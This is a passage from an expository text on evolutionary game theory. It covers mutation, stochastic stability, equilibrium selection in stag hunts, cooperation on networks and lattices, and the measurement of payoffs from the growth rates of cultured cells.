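where F and G are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. This term depends on the payoffs themselves and not only on their differences, because the type with more offspring also produces more mutants. The prisoner's dilemma with rows (3, 0) and (5, 1) and the deadlock with rows (3, 3) and (5, 4) have the same u and v, but with m = 0.01 the first settles at about 1% cooperators and the second at about 4%.

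Setting P = 0 therefore changes the dynamics when strategies mutate. *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games* (2019) uses this normalisation and finds that a population of defectors remains a rest point at every error rate, because defectors who earn nothing have no offspring who could mutate. In the snowdrift game this rest point is unstable, so a few cooperators are enough to move the population to a mixture of the two strategies. *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (2023) studies the same four types with T and S as random variables, to allow for uncertainty about the payoffs.

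With two strategies, neither kind of mutation can make the population cycle, because x moves along a line and, to cycle, would have to pass the same point in both directions. Mittal and colleagues find that lasting cycles are possible if individuals respond to outdated information about the population.

### The stationary distribution

The replicator equation only approximates how a finite population evolves. Sandholm's lecture notes on stochastic evolutionary game dynamics show that, over any fixed length of time, a large enough population will almost certainly stay close to the equation's path. But over unlimited time, a population whose members can switch to either strategy at any mixture will visit every mixture infinitely often, including those that selection opposes.

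The pairwise imitation process is a convenient model for calculating how often. In the version that Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) use in *How small are small mutation rates?*, each step begins with the choice of a random individual. With probability μ it switches to the other strategy. Otherwise it compares its payoff with that of another random individual and copies that individual's strategy with probability

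1/(1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − its own))).

The number β measures the strength of selection. At β = 0, the individual copies half the time regardless of payoffs. When β is large, it nearly always copies an individual with a higher payoff and almost never copies one with a lower payoff.

Let ψ(i) be the share of time with i cooperators. The number of cooperators changes by at most one per step, so between two moves from i to i + 1 there must be a move back. In the long run, moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent, which gives

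ψ(i + 1)/ψ(i) = (probability of moving up from i)/(probability of moving down from i + 1).

Multiplying these ratios in order from i = 0 gives the whole distribution, except for a constant factor that makes the shares add up to 1.

Without selection, the shape of the distribution depends on the mutation rate. According to *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, the critical rate is 1/(N + 2), or about 1.9% for N = 50. Below this rate, the population spends most of its time near the two uniform states, because chance eliminates one strategy before the next mutation arrives, while above it the distribution peaks in the middle.

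Selection gives the distribution a different shape in each of the four types of game. When mutations are rare, the distribution has a single peak where everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and where everyone cooperates in a harmony game. More frequent mutation moves the peak inwards, as in the replicator equation. In a stag hunt, the distribution has a peak at each end, usually of very different heights.

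In a snowdrift game, the distribution peaks near x*. For large populations in the pairwise imitation process, the standard deviation of x is approximately 1/√(βN(u + v)). In the running example with β = 1, this is 8 percentage points when N = 50, where the peak is at 15 cooperators, and less than 1 point when N = 5,000. *The Inherent Randomness of Evolving Populations* (2013) gives a symmetric hawk-dove game in which the distribution stays centred on the equilibrium even when half of all offspring mutate, but x* is one half in that game, so mutation and selection push towards the same point.

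### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

Under the replicator equation, the outcome of a stag hunt depends on the starting mixture of strategies. With mutation, a finite population eventually reaches both all stag and all hare wherever it starts, so it makes sense to ask in which state it spends more time.

Two properties could decide this. A strategy is payoff-dominant if everyone gets more when all use it, which for cooperation means R > P. It is risk-dominant if it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. For cooperation this means

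R + S > T + P.

In the stag hunt with rows (4, 0) and (3, 3), hunting stags is payoff-dominant because two stag hunters get 4 each, while two rabbit hunters get 3 each. But against an opponent who chooses by coin toss, a stag hunter averages 2 and a rabbit hunter gets 3, so hunting rabbits is risk-dominant. If rabbits are worth only 1, hunting stags is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

The risk-dominant strategy also has the larger basin of attraction. Rearranging the condition gives S − P > T − R, or v > u. Both are negative in a stag hunt, so v is smaller in magnitude and x* = v/(u + v) is below one half. Cooperators then win from every starting share between x* and 1, which is more than half of the range.

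### Counting mistakes

Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that evolutionary stability does not capture how a population behaves in the long run when chance keeps disturbing it. They proposed stochastic stability instead. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the disturbances become vanishingly rare. In a stag hunt, both uniform populations are evolutionarily stable, but usually only one is stochastically stable.

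In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed that the population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium when mutations are rare. In a simple version of their model, everyone switches each period to the strategy that currently pays more on average against the rest of the population. Each individual then makes a mistake with a small probability ε and plays the other strategy. The population moves from one uniform state to the other only if enough individuals make a mistake in the same period to carry it past x*. If too few do, they switch back in the next period.

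With N = 20 and x* = 3/4, leaving the all-cooperate population takes 5 simultaneous mistakes and leaving the all-defect population takes 16 (rather than Nx* = 15, because nobody plays against themselves). With ε = 0.01, five or more mistakes coincide about once in 730,000 periods, and sixteen or more about once in 2 × 10²⁸. Halving ε makes the first wait roughly 2⁵ = 32 times longer and the second roughly 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times longer. As ε approaches zero, the share of time the population spends hunting rabbits (defecting) therefore approaches 100%, although everyone would be better off hunting stags (cooperating).

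### One random partner per period

*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) reached the opposite conclusion by changing how individuals meet. In the model of Kandori and his colleagues, each strategy earns its average payoff against the whole population. Robson and Vega-Redondo instead pair individuals at random, once per period, and compare what the two strategies actually earned. The payoff-dominant strategy then becomes stochastically stable, even if the other is risk-dominant.

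The difference is that a few stag hunters can now do well by luck. Suppose two of 20 rabbit hunters switch to stags by mistake and happen to meet each other. Both get 4, while the rabbit hunters get 3, so everyone switches to stags. This takes only two mistakes and one lucky pairing, which happens about once in 1,200 periods with ε = 0.01. For a population of stag hunters to switch to rabbits, at least five must make a mistake. If only four do, and all four meet stag hunters, the remaining 16 stag hunters still average 3, the same as the rabbit hunters. Five mistakes with suitable pairings occur about once in 1.4 million periods.

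The result therefore depends on selection acting on payoffs from a single random match. In the model of Roca and colleagues, where only one pair played before each birth, defectors won the stag hunt from almost any start, so few encounters do not always favour stag hunters. In the present model everyone plays, and a rare strategy can earn a high average payoff if its few users meet each other.

The conclusion also depends on the size of the population. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, proves that the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable if N is below

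(2R − S − T)/(R − T).

This limit is 5 in the running example. In a population of four, a single rabbit hunter gets 3 while the three stag hunters average 8/3, because one of them gets nothing. It then takes two mistakes to start stag hunting but only one to end it. The limit can be much higher if R is only slightly above T.

A very large population can also favour the risk-dominant strategy. Miękisz proves that if only one individual at a time reconsiders and the mutation rate stays fixed, nearly everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy once the population is large enough. With so many pairs, the luck of the matching averages out, and realised payoffs come close to expected ones. Repeating the matching many times per period has the same effect. But if everyone reconsiders at once, the payoff-dominant strategy wins even in large populations, because two stag hunters who happen to be paired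 with each other can still convert everyone in one period.

A claim about the long run of a stag hunt therefore needs to specify the matching, the revision rule, the population size and the mutation rate, as well as the four payoffs.

### Waiting times

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, raised a different objection to the model of Kandori and his colleagues. When anyone in a large population may meet anyone else, the selected state can take so long to appear that history largely determines what people do. In the example above, 20 stag hunters who make mistakes 1% of the time will keep hunting stags for about 2,000 years if a period is a day. With 100 hunters, 25 mistakes have to coincide, and the expected wait is about 10²⁷ periods.

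For most purposes, it is better to predict that such a population stays in whichever basin it started in, as it does under the replicator equation. Ellison found that evolutionary forces are more likely to determine the outcome within a reasonable time if people interact with only a few neighbours. Montanari and Saberi show in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* that even then, convergence is slow when the network is well connected.

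Robson and Vega-Redondo also point out that random matching shortens the wait, because it takes so few mistakes for the population to start hunting stags. Similar caution applies in biology, where many arguments rely on stationary distributions, as Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) note in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*. These distributions describe a population only after the effect of its starting point has worn off.

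### The rare-mutation formula

In Kandori's model, selection always moves the population toward the strategy with the higher payoff, and only mistakes are random. If copying is random too, as in the pairwise imitation process, even a single mutant's strategy can take over a uniform population, because it can spread past x* by chance.

When mutations are so rare that each mutant's descendants take over or die out before the next mutation, the population is almost always uniform. It leaves the all-defect state at a rate equal to the mutation rate times the fixation probability of a lone cooperator, and leaves the all-cooperate state at the mutation rate times the fixation probability of a lone defector. The ratio of time in all-cooperate to time in all-defect therefore equals the cooperator's fixation probability divided by the defector's.

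Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, calculate the ratio for pairwise imitation. With i cooperators, the probability that their number falls divided by the probability that it rises is e^(−βA), where A is the payoff advantage of cooperating. Multiplying these ratios over all i from 1 to N − 1 means adding up the advantages in the exponent. The natural logarithm of the ratio of times is then

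β[N(R + S − T − P)/2 − (R − P)].

The first term contains the condition for risk dominance and grows with N. The second is the correction for not playing against oneself.

For the stag hunt with N = 50 and β = 0.1, the logarithm is 0.1 × (−50 − 1) = −5.1. The population spends e^5.1, or about 164, times as long in all-defect as in all-cooperate, so it is in all-defect 99.4% of the time. If rabbits are worth only 1, the logarithm is +4.7 and the population hunts stags 99.1% of the time. The same formula gives about 99.95% all-defect in the prisoner's dilemma and 99.1% all-cooperate in the harmony game. An observer who saw only these percentages could not tell a stag hunt from a game in which one strategy is always better.

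The figure depends on the strength of selection, β. With β = 0.01, the stag hunt population spends only about 62% of its time in all-defect, since drift matters more. Stronger selection makes the result more lopsided but much slower to appear. With β = 0.1, a lone rabbit hunter takes over a stag-hunting population about once in 42 attempts, and a lone stag hunter takes over a rabbit-hunting population about once in 6,900. With β = 1, the rabbit hunter succeeds about once in 2,500 attempts and the stag hunter once in more than 10²⁵. Ellison's objection applies again, and Antal and colleagues make the same point about strong selection in their model.

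The threshold of one half in this rule is different from the one-third law, which applies to single mutants. If x* is 0.4, selection opposes lone mutants of both types under the one-third law, but a lone defector is less likely to take over than a lone cooperator, so the population still spends more time cooperating.

### Frequent mutations

When mutations are common, fixation probabilities no longer determine the distribution, but Antal and colleagues prove that the same condition still shows which strategy is more common on average. For any mutation rate and any β, cooperators make up more than half of the population over time if

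R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2).

This condition holds exactly when the logarithm in the rare-mutation formula is positive. The proof uses a symmetry between mixtures with i cooperators and mixtures with N − i. If the two sides of the condition are equal, the advantage of cooperating at one mixture equals the disadvantage at the other, so the population spends equal time at both and cooperators make up half the population on average. Raising R or S makes cooperators more likely to increase at every mixture and so raises their average share above one half, while raising T or P has the opposite effect.

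The condition applies to all four types of game. Antal and colleagues give an example with payoff rows (10, 3) and (11, 1), whose signs make it a snowdrift game. Defectors are more common in populations of up to 17, the two strategies are equally common at 18, and cooperators are more common from 19 on.

Payoffs from different opponents must add up, and payoffs must affect reproduction or copying only through their difference. The Moran process with fitness 1 − w + w × payoff meets the second requirement only when w is small. This is consistent with the earlier snowdrift calculation, in which the strategy more likely to survive changed between w = 1/2 and w = 1.

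### Why rare is not rare enough in snowdrift

At most realistic mutation rates, the rare-mutation formula gives the wrong answer for the snowdrift game with N = 50 and β = 1. The logarithm in the formula is −28, which would mean a population made up almost entirely of defectors. The formula assumes that one strategy disappears before the next mutation arrives, but in a snowdrift game the two strategies coexist for a time that grows exponentially with N. The population is uniform most of the time only if the average wait between mutations is longer than that.

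The stationary distribution for this example shows how rare mutations must be. If the mutation rate μ is 1 in 1,000, the population is mixed about 99% of the time, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around roughly 30%. At 1 in 100,000, it is still mixed slightly more than half the time. It spends nearly all its time in all-defect only at much lower rates. In the stag hunt with N = 50 and β = 0.1, however, the population is uniform about 98% of the time at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

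Wu and colleagues quantify this difference with general bounds. They measure the error of the rare-mutation formula as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate shares of time at each mixture. For every type except snowdrift, the error is small if μ is well below a threshold of order 1/(N ln N). For snowdrift, μ must be below a threshold of order e^(−N)/√N. At N = 50 these expressions are about 1/200 and 3 × 10⁻²³, although the exact thresholds also depend on the payoffs and on β.

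The exponential bound assumes that β stays fixed as the population grows. If βN is only about 1, selection is too weak to keep the population near x*, and Wu and colleagues find that the milder bound also applies to snowdrift.

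## Adjusting the prediction when individuals meet only neighbours

The predictions so far assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But many organisms stay close to where they were born, and people mostly deal with the same few others. If strategies also spread locally, because offspring settle next to their parents or people copy those around them, neighbours tend to use the same strategy. Cooperators then meet cooperators more often than defectors do, so a strategy that loses in a well-mixed population can win even though the payoffs are the same.

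### How neighbours come to be alike

Researchers usually represent such a population as a network, or graph, whose links connect the individuals who play each other. In the simplest networks everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. On a square lattice, k is 4 if only horizontal and vertical neighbours count, and 8 if diagonal ones count too.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, calculate how alike neighbours become under weak selection. The overall share of cooperators, x, then changes so slowly that local clusters have time to settle at each value of x. A neighbour of a cooperator cooperates with probability

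[(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1),

and a neighbour of a defector cooperates with probability

(k − 2)x/(k − 1).

With four neighbours and equal numbers of both types, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The difference between them is always 1/(k − 1), so clustering is weaker when individuals have more neighbours.

The effect matters most for rare types. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator gets S in nearly every encounter. On a network with k = 4, about one in three of its neighbours cooperates, however rare cooperators are overall, so its payoff also depends on R. Likewise, rare defectors often meet each other and get P instead of T.

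### The two signs on a network

Ohtsuki and Nowak found that the share of cooperators still follows a replicator equation, but with an amount m added to S and taken from T:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator gets | R | S + m |
| a defector gets | T − m | P |

The prediction therefore depends on the signs of u − m and v + m. These quantities still sum to u + v, so the mixed equilibrium moves from v/(u + v) to (v + m)/(u + v).

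The value of m depends on how strategies spread. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, with chances proportional to their fitness. This gives

m = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The formula requires k to be at least 3. As k grows, m approaches zero and the well-mixed prediction returns.

In the donation game, where a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour b, u is c and v is −c. The formula then gives

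v + m = k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)],

and u − m is the same number with the opposite sign. Both signs flip when b/c exceeds k, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game. With b = 5, c = 1 and four neighbours, for example, u falls from 1 to −0.4 and v rises from −1 to 0.4, so cooperators take over. With five neighbours the game is exactly on the boundary, and with six, defectors win.

The threshold can also be found by counting. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacancy. Both received the same payoff from the individual that died. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them, because (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it is ahead if b is greater than kc. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived the same threshold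 from fixation probabilities in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*.

In the donation game the two signs always flip together, but in other prisoner's dilemmas one can flip without the other. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples with k = 3. With rows (5, 0) and (8, 1), m is 2, so u changes from 3 to 1 and v from −1 to 1. The game becomes a snowdrift game, and half the population cooperates. With rows (15, 0) and (16, 8), m is 3, so u changes from 1 to −2 and v from −8 to −5. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperators take over if they start as more than 5/7 of the population.

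The sign of R − P matters here, as it did in small populations. The prisoner's dilemma with rows (3, 0) and (5, 1) and the deadlock with rows (3, 3) and (5, 4) have the same u and v, but with four neighbours m is 0.5 in the first and −0.7 in the second. Clustering helps cooperators only if they do well with each other, and in a deadlock defectors do better with each other than cooperators do.

### Who competes with whom

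Under birth-death updating, the order of events is reversed. An individual from anywhere in the population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The formula becomes

m = (v − u)/(k − 2).

In the donation game this gives v + m = −kc/(k − 2), which is negative for any benefit b, so defectors always win. This happens because direct neighbours now compete to replace each other. A cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the competing defector has, which is worth b. But it also gives b to that defector and gets nothing back, so the two benefits cancel and only the cost kc remains.

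Birth-death updating never changes the signs of a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game. In both, v − u has the same sign as v, so m increases the dominant strategy's advantage. In the other two types of game, birth-death updating moves the mixed equilibrium further from one half, multiplying the distance by k/(k − 2).

The table compares the two rules for the four example games, with four neighbours:

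| Game | u and v | Death-birth: u − m and v + m | Outcome | Birth-death: u − m and v + m | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | Defectors win | 3.5, −2.5 | Defectors win |
| Snowdrift | 2, 1 | 0.9, 2.1 | 70% cooperate | 2.5, 0.5 | 17% cooperate |
| Stag hunt | −1, −3 | −1.2, −2.8 | Cooperators need more than 70% at the start | 0, −4 | Defectors win |
| Harmony | −1, 1 | −2.4, 2.4 | Cooperators win | −2, 2 | Cooperators win |

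In a well-mixed population, a third of the snowdrift players cooperate. With the same payoffs and network, death-birth updating more than doubles this share and birth-death updating halves it. Under birth-death updating, the stag hunt lies exactly on the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma, and it would become a prisoner's dilemma if each player had three neighbours.

Death-birth updating can also help a population reach the better equilibrium of a stag hunt. In the game with payoff rows (2.8, 0) and (1, 2), cooperation is payoff-dominant but defection is risk-dominant, and cooperators must exceed 53% of a well-mixed population to take over. When each individual has four neighbours, the threshold falls to 45%, so cooperation has the larger basin of attraction.

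Ohtsuki and Nowak also analyse two rules that describe learning better than reproduction. Pairwise comparison, which is pairwise imitation between neighbours, gives the same results as birth-death updating. Under the rule they call imitation, an individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness. Cooperators then win the donation game if b/c exceeds k + 2. Roca and colleagues restate these formulas in their review but swap the labels for imitation and death-birth updating, so the original paper is the safer source.

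### How far the formula reaches

The calculation treats the network as an infinite tree, in which no path of links leads back to its starting point. According to Ohtsuki and Nowak, this is a good approximation for large random networks in which everyone has k neighbours, since these have few short loops, whereas a lattice has many. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* extends the approach to games with more than two players, but still assumes that selection is weak and that everyone has the same number of neighbours.

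Simulations by Ohtsuki, Hauert and their colleagues suggested that the b/c rule also works when individuals have different numbers of neighbours, if k is the average number. The rule fails on a star, where one individual in the centre is linked to all the others and they are linked only to it. The average number of neighbours there is just under 2, so the rule would predict that cooperators do well whenever b is at least twice c. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, report an exact result for death-birth updating with mutation under weak selection. On a star, cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run only if R + S exceeds T + P, which is the same condition as in a large well-mixed population. The donation game never meets this condition, because R + S is b − 2c and T + P is b.

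### Lattices and other networks without hubs

No formula covers strong selection on all these networks, so researchers rely on simulations. Roca and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 playing games with R = 1, P = 0, S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2. They averaged 100 runs for each game. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds and usually started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. To separate the effect of spatial arrangement from that of having few neighbours, they compared square lattices with random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours.

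The main series used the replicator rule, under which individuals copy a neighbour who has a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference. This rule follows the replicator equation in a well-mixed population, so any change in the outcome comes from the network.

Under this rule, harmony games still end in full cooperation, and most prisoner's dilemmas still end in full defection, with exceptions only near the boundaries. Lattices clearly increase cooperation in stag hunts and reduce it by a smaller amount in snowdrift games.

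The size of the effect depends on how many of an individual's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. On a lattice with k = 4 none are, and the results are close to those for a random network. With k = 6 or 8 many are, and the lattice has a much stronger effect. Overlapping neighbourhoods preserve patches where cooperators happened to be common at the start. Suppose the overall share of cooperators equals x* but is higher in one patch. In a stag hunt, cooperators in that patch get a higher payoff than defectors, so the patch grows, whereas in a snowdrift game they get a lower payoff and the patch shrinks.

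The results change when individuals always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, if that payoff is higher than their own. Martin Nowak and Robert May used this rule in 1992 when they found that cooperators could survive in a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, a result that started much of this research. Their game has R = 1, S = 0, P close to 0 and T between 1 and 2, which puts it almost on the boundary with snowdrift. On a lattice with k = 8, a defector at a straight border with cooperators has three cooperating neighbours and gets 3T, while the cooperators next to it have five and get 5. If T is below 5/3, the defector copies them and the cooperators advance.

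With this rule, lattices with k = 6 or 8 increase cooperation in many prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games as well as in stag hunts. A small, straight-edged block of cooperators can take over the population, so the outcome hardly depends on the initial share of cooperators, though it still does under the replicator rule.

The timing of strategy changes matters less. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance had reported that cooperation in one game disappeared when individuals changed strategy one at a time instead of all at once. Roca and colleagues found that timing made almost no difference under the replicator rule. When everyone copied the best neighbour, it made a difference mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, close to the game Huberman and Glance had studied.

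Weak selection makes the choice of network less important. Roca and colleagues repeated the simulations with pairwise imitation and lowered β, the strength of selection, from 10 to 0.01. As β fell, the effect of the lattice shrank and became more similar in stag hunts and snowdrift games. This is consistent with the formulas for m. When R = 1 and P = 0, S and T affect m only through their difference, so a stag hunt and a snowdrift game with the same S − T have the same m. Results from the weak-selection formula and from strong-selection simulations are not interchangeable.

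### Choosing the best reply

All these rules involve copying. Under best response, individuals instead choose the strategy that gives the higher payoff against their neighbours' current strategies. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* reports simulations of this rule on lattices, random networks and networks with hubs. When half the population cooperated at the start, the type of network made practically no difference to the average cooperation in any of the four quadrants.

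In snowdrift games, the share of cooperators changed in steps as the payoffs varied. This makes sense because the number of cooperators among an individual's eight neighbours can take only nine values, so the individual's best reply changes only at certain payoffs.

The network did matter in stag hunts that started from other mixtures. If a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at the start, cooperators win in a quarter of the stag hunts on this map (those with x* below one third), but on lattices they won in about half. When two thirds cooperated at the start, cooperators on lattices again won in about half, compared with three quarters in a well-mixed population.

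The shape of the borders between clusters explains this. At a kink in a border on a lattice with k = 8, an individual has four cooperating and four defecting neighbours. Its best reply is therefore the risk-dominant strategy, so that strategy's cluster expands whatever the overall share of cooperators. In the stag hunt with rows (4, 0) and (3, 3), clusters of rabbit hunters expand, but clusters of stag hunters expand instead if rabbits are worth only 1.

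Straight borders between the two strategies can stop moving, and some runs ended with both strategies present. Such runs became rare as the lattice grew, so the prediction for a large population is still that one strategy wins, unless the starting share is very close to 0 or 1.

### Hubs and changing links

In many real networks a few individuals, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) examines how this inequality affects the games. Roca and colleagues report the same general pattern under the replicator rule, using networks with an average of eight neighbours. Cooperation increased clearly in snowdrift games, and less in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, as they moved from networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours to random networks with moderate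 variation and then to networks with large hubs.

In these simulations payoffs add up over all neighbours, so a hub usually earns more than the individuals around it, who then copy its strategy. A cooperating hub earns even more as its neighbours become cooperators, whereas a defecting hub soon loses the cooperators it was exploiting. Hubs favour cooperation most when S is positive, because every additional neighbour then raises a cooperator's total payoff, even if that neighbour defects. With P = 0, a positive S means a positive v, which is why the effect is strongest in snowdrift games.

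The advantage depends on hubs keeping their neighbours. Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, started with equal numbers of both types on networks with hubs and redrew all the links at regular intervals. Individuals kept their strategies but got new neighbours. The table gives the average final share of cooperators over each quadrant:

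| Rule | Links | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Fixed | 13.1% | 82.3% | 61.5% |
| Replicator rule | Redrawn every ten rounds | 2.5% | 77.8% | 49.0% |
| Replicator rule | Redrawn every round | 0.9% | 57.2% | 36.4% |
| Copy the best | Fixed | 3.0% | 86.3% | 59.7% |
| Copy the best | Redrawn every ten rounds | 2.7% | 89.0% | 58.2% |
| Copy the best | Redrawn every round | 2.1% | 87.0% | 53.8% |

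For a well-mixed population, the replicator equation gives average cooperation of 0% in prisoner's dilemmas and 50% in each of the other two quadrants. With fixed links, the replicator rule produces more cooperation in all three. When the links change every round, the gain in prisoner's dilemmas almost disappears and cooperation in stag hunts falls below the well-mixed average, so changing partners doesn't simply restore the well-mixed prediction. Copying the best neighbour is much less sensitive to changing links, but it produces little cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas even when links are fixed.

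Antonioni and Tomassini acknowledge that redrawing every link at once is unrealistic. In a second experiment they swapped the partners of two links at a time, which left everyone's number of neighbours unchanged. With one swap for every ten individual updates, average cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas under the replicator rule fell from 13.1% to 5.5%, and with one swap per update it fell to 1.7%. In snowdrift games it fell from 82.5% to 69.9% and 59.1% respectively. Applying results for fixed networks to a real population requires knowing that relationships last much longer than strategies do.

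### Does space help cooperators in a snowdrift game?

In *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, Hauert and Doebeli (2004) challenged the common view that space favours cooperation. They set R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r is the cost of cooperating relative to its benefit. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators is then 1 − r. On a lattice where each individual has eight neighbours, they found a lower share for most values of r. They argued that this happens because the game's payoffs make it hard for clusters of cooperators to form and grow.

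Roca and colleagues doubt that the game alone can explain the result. The predicted equilibrium doesn't jump at the boundary between snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma, so the behaviour of clusters should not change abruptly there either. They point out that Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, whereas individuals in Nowak and May's model copied their best neighbour. When Roca and colleagues applied the same rule to both games, the lattice increased cooperation in both when T was low and reduced it when T was high. The change came at about T = 1.15 under the replicator rule and about T = 1.7 when individuals copied their best neighbour.

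Using best response, Sysi-Aho and colleagues got a different result for the same snowdrift games. A lattice increased cooperation when r was large and reduced it when r was small. Under weak selection, Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas predict that death-birth updating always raises the share of cooperators, while birth-death updating raises it only if b/c exceeds 3/2, or equivalently if r is below 1/2. Here b is the value of an open road and c is the total effort of clearing it. So Hauert and Doebeli's finding holds for the rule they used, but not for snowdrift games in general.

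Yeast experiments also conflicted with Hauert and Doebeli's result. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, and others use the resulting sugar without making the enzyme. In well-mixed cultures the two types coexist, as in a snowdrift game. In a 2010 talk, *Games microbes play*, Gore reported that spatial structure always helped the cooperators in his group's experiments, and he noted the conflict.

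The abstract of the talk does not explain the disagreement, but the two settings differ in several ways:

- **How types spread.** On the lattice, individuals copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and the number of individuals is fixed. Yeast cells divide, and in a spatial population their offspring tend to stay nearby. If cells compete for free space around them, death-birth updating may be the better model, and it predicts more cooperation.
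- **Who benefits.** A lattice cooperator affects exactly eight neighbours. About 99% of the sugar that a yeast cell produces diffuses away before the cell can take it up, and how far it travels determines how much of it reaches other producers.
- **How benefits add up.** Payoffs on the lattice are sums over separate pairs. Gore explains the coexistence in yeast with a model in which benefits are nonlinear, so the value of more sugar depends on how much there already is.
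- **Fixed or flexible behaviour.** Lattice cooperators always cooperate. Normal yeast cells reduce enzyme production when glucose is plentiful, so they save much of the cost when surrounded by other producers.

The first difference seems the most likely explanation, because changing the update rule is enough to reverse the result in the models. The talk's findings alone cannot confirm this, since all four differences were present at once. A lattice model with yeast payoffs and several update rules would help separate their effects.

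### Lattices that never settle

Some lattices never reach a steady pattern. Aydogmus maps the payoffs for which this happens on a square lattice where each individual has four neighbours. All individuals update at the same moment, each adopting the strategy of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + u and S = v, with u and v between −1 and 1. The rule involves no chance, so for given payoffs the initial pattern determines all later ones.

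The signs of u and v mean something different under this rule. A lone cooperator among defectors gets 4v, and each defector next to it gets 1 + u, so the cooperator can spread only if v is greater than (1 + u)/4, not merely positive. The threshold is higher because the cooperator competes with the four defectors who profit from it, whereas in a well-mixed population it would compete with all defectors, nearly all of whom get P.

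To detect chaos, Aydogmus runs two copies of a lattice that differ at a few sites. If the copies become identical again, or nearly so, the lattice is orderly in the long run. If they stay different indefinitely, it is chaotic. Aydogmus repeated this with 20%, 50% and 80% cooperators at the start, and found that the same three lines bound the region of lasting chaos each time. Each line marks a tie between two payoffs:

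| Line | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1/3 | 4, with four cooperating neighbours | 3(1 + u), with three |
| v = 2u − 1 | 3 + v, with three | 2(1 + u), with two |
| v = u/3 | 1 + 3v, with one | 1 + u, with one |

Lasting chaos requires u above 1/3, so that defectors can erode even the inside of a cluster. Cooperators must also be able to form new clusters, which requires v above 2u − 1 when u is below 3/5, and above u/3 when u is larger. When both conditions hold, clusters keep breaking up and re-forming.

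These boundaries allow lasting chaos in about 55% of the snowdrift quadrant and less than 3% of the prisoner's dilemma quadrant. After rescaling, the snowdrift game with rows (3, 1) and (5, 0) has u = 2/3 and v = 1/3, which is inside the region where chaos can last. The prisoner's dilemma with rows (3, 0) and (5, 1) has u = 1 and v = −1/2, which is well outside it.

Harmony games and stag hunts settle, although some are chaotic at first. In a harmony game that starts with 20% cooperators, for example, small differences between the two copies can grow for a while, but they disappear once everyone cooperates. Whether this happens depends on the initial share of cooperators as well as the payoffs.

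In some small areas, mostly in the snowdrift quadrant, very small differences die out but larger ones persist. Aydogmus still found this on lattices of up to 200 by 200 sites and over 100,000 rounds, so small lattices or short runs are unlikely to explain it. However, the sharp boundaries depend on simultaneous, error-free copying, and Aydogmus expects randomness to blur them.

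## Measuring the signs in living populations

The predictions so far assume known payoffs, but in a living population a biologist has to measure them, usually as growth rates. Wölfl, te Rietmole and colleagues (2021) note in *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* that earlier matrix-game models of cancer used payoffs that nobody had measured directly. The most direct method is to grow two types together in different proportions and record how fast each multiplies.

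### From growth rates to payoffs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Mix the two types at several starting shares, from mostly one type to mostly the other, and also grow each type alone. The types need a visible difference, such as fluorescent proteins of two colours, so that one can count them separately.
2. Measure how fast each type grows in every culture. If a type increases from N₁ to N₂ cells in t hours, its growth rate is ln(N₂/N₁)/t.
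3. Plot each type's growth rate against the share of cooperators, x, and fit a straight line to each.
4. Read the payoffs at the ends of the lines. The cooperators' line gives S at x = 0 and R at x = 1. The defectors' line gives P at x = 0 and T at x = 1.
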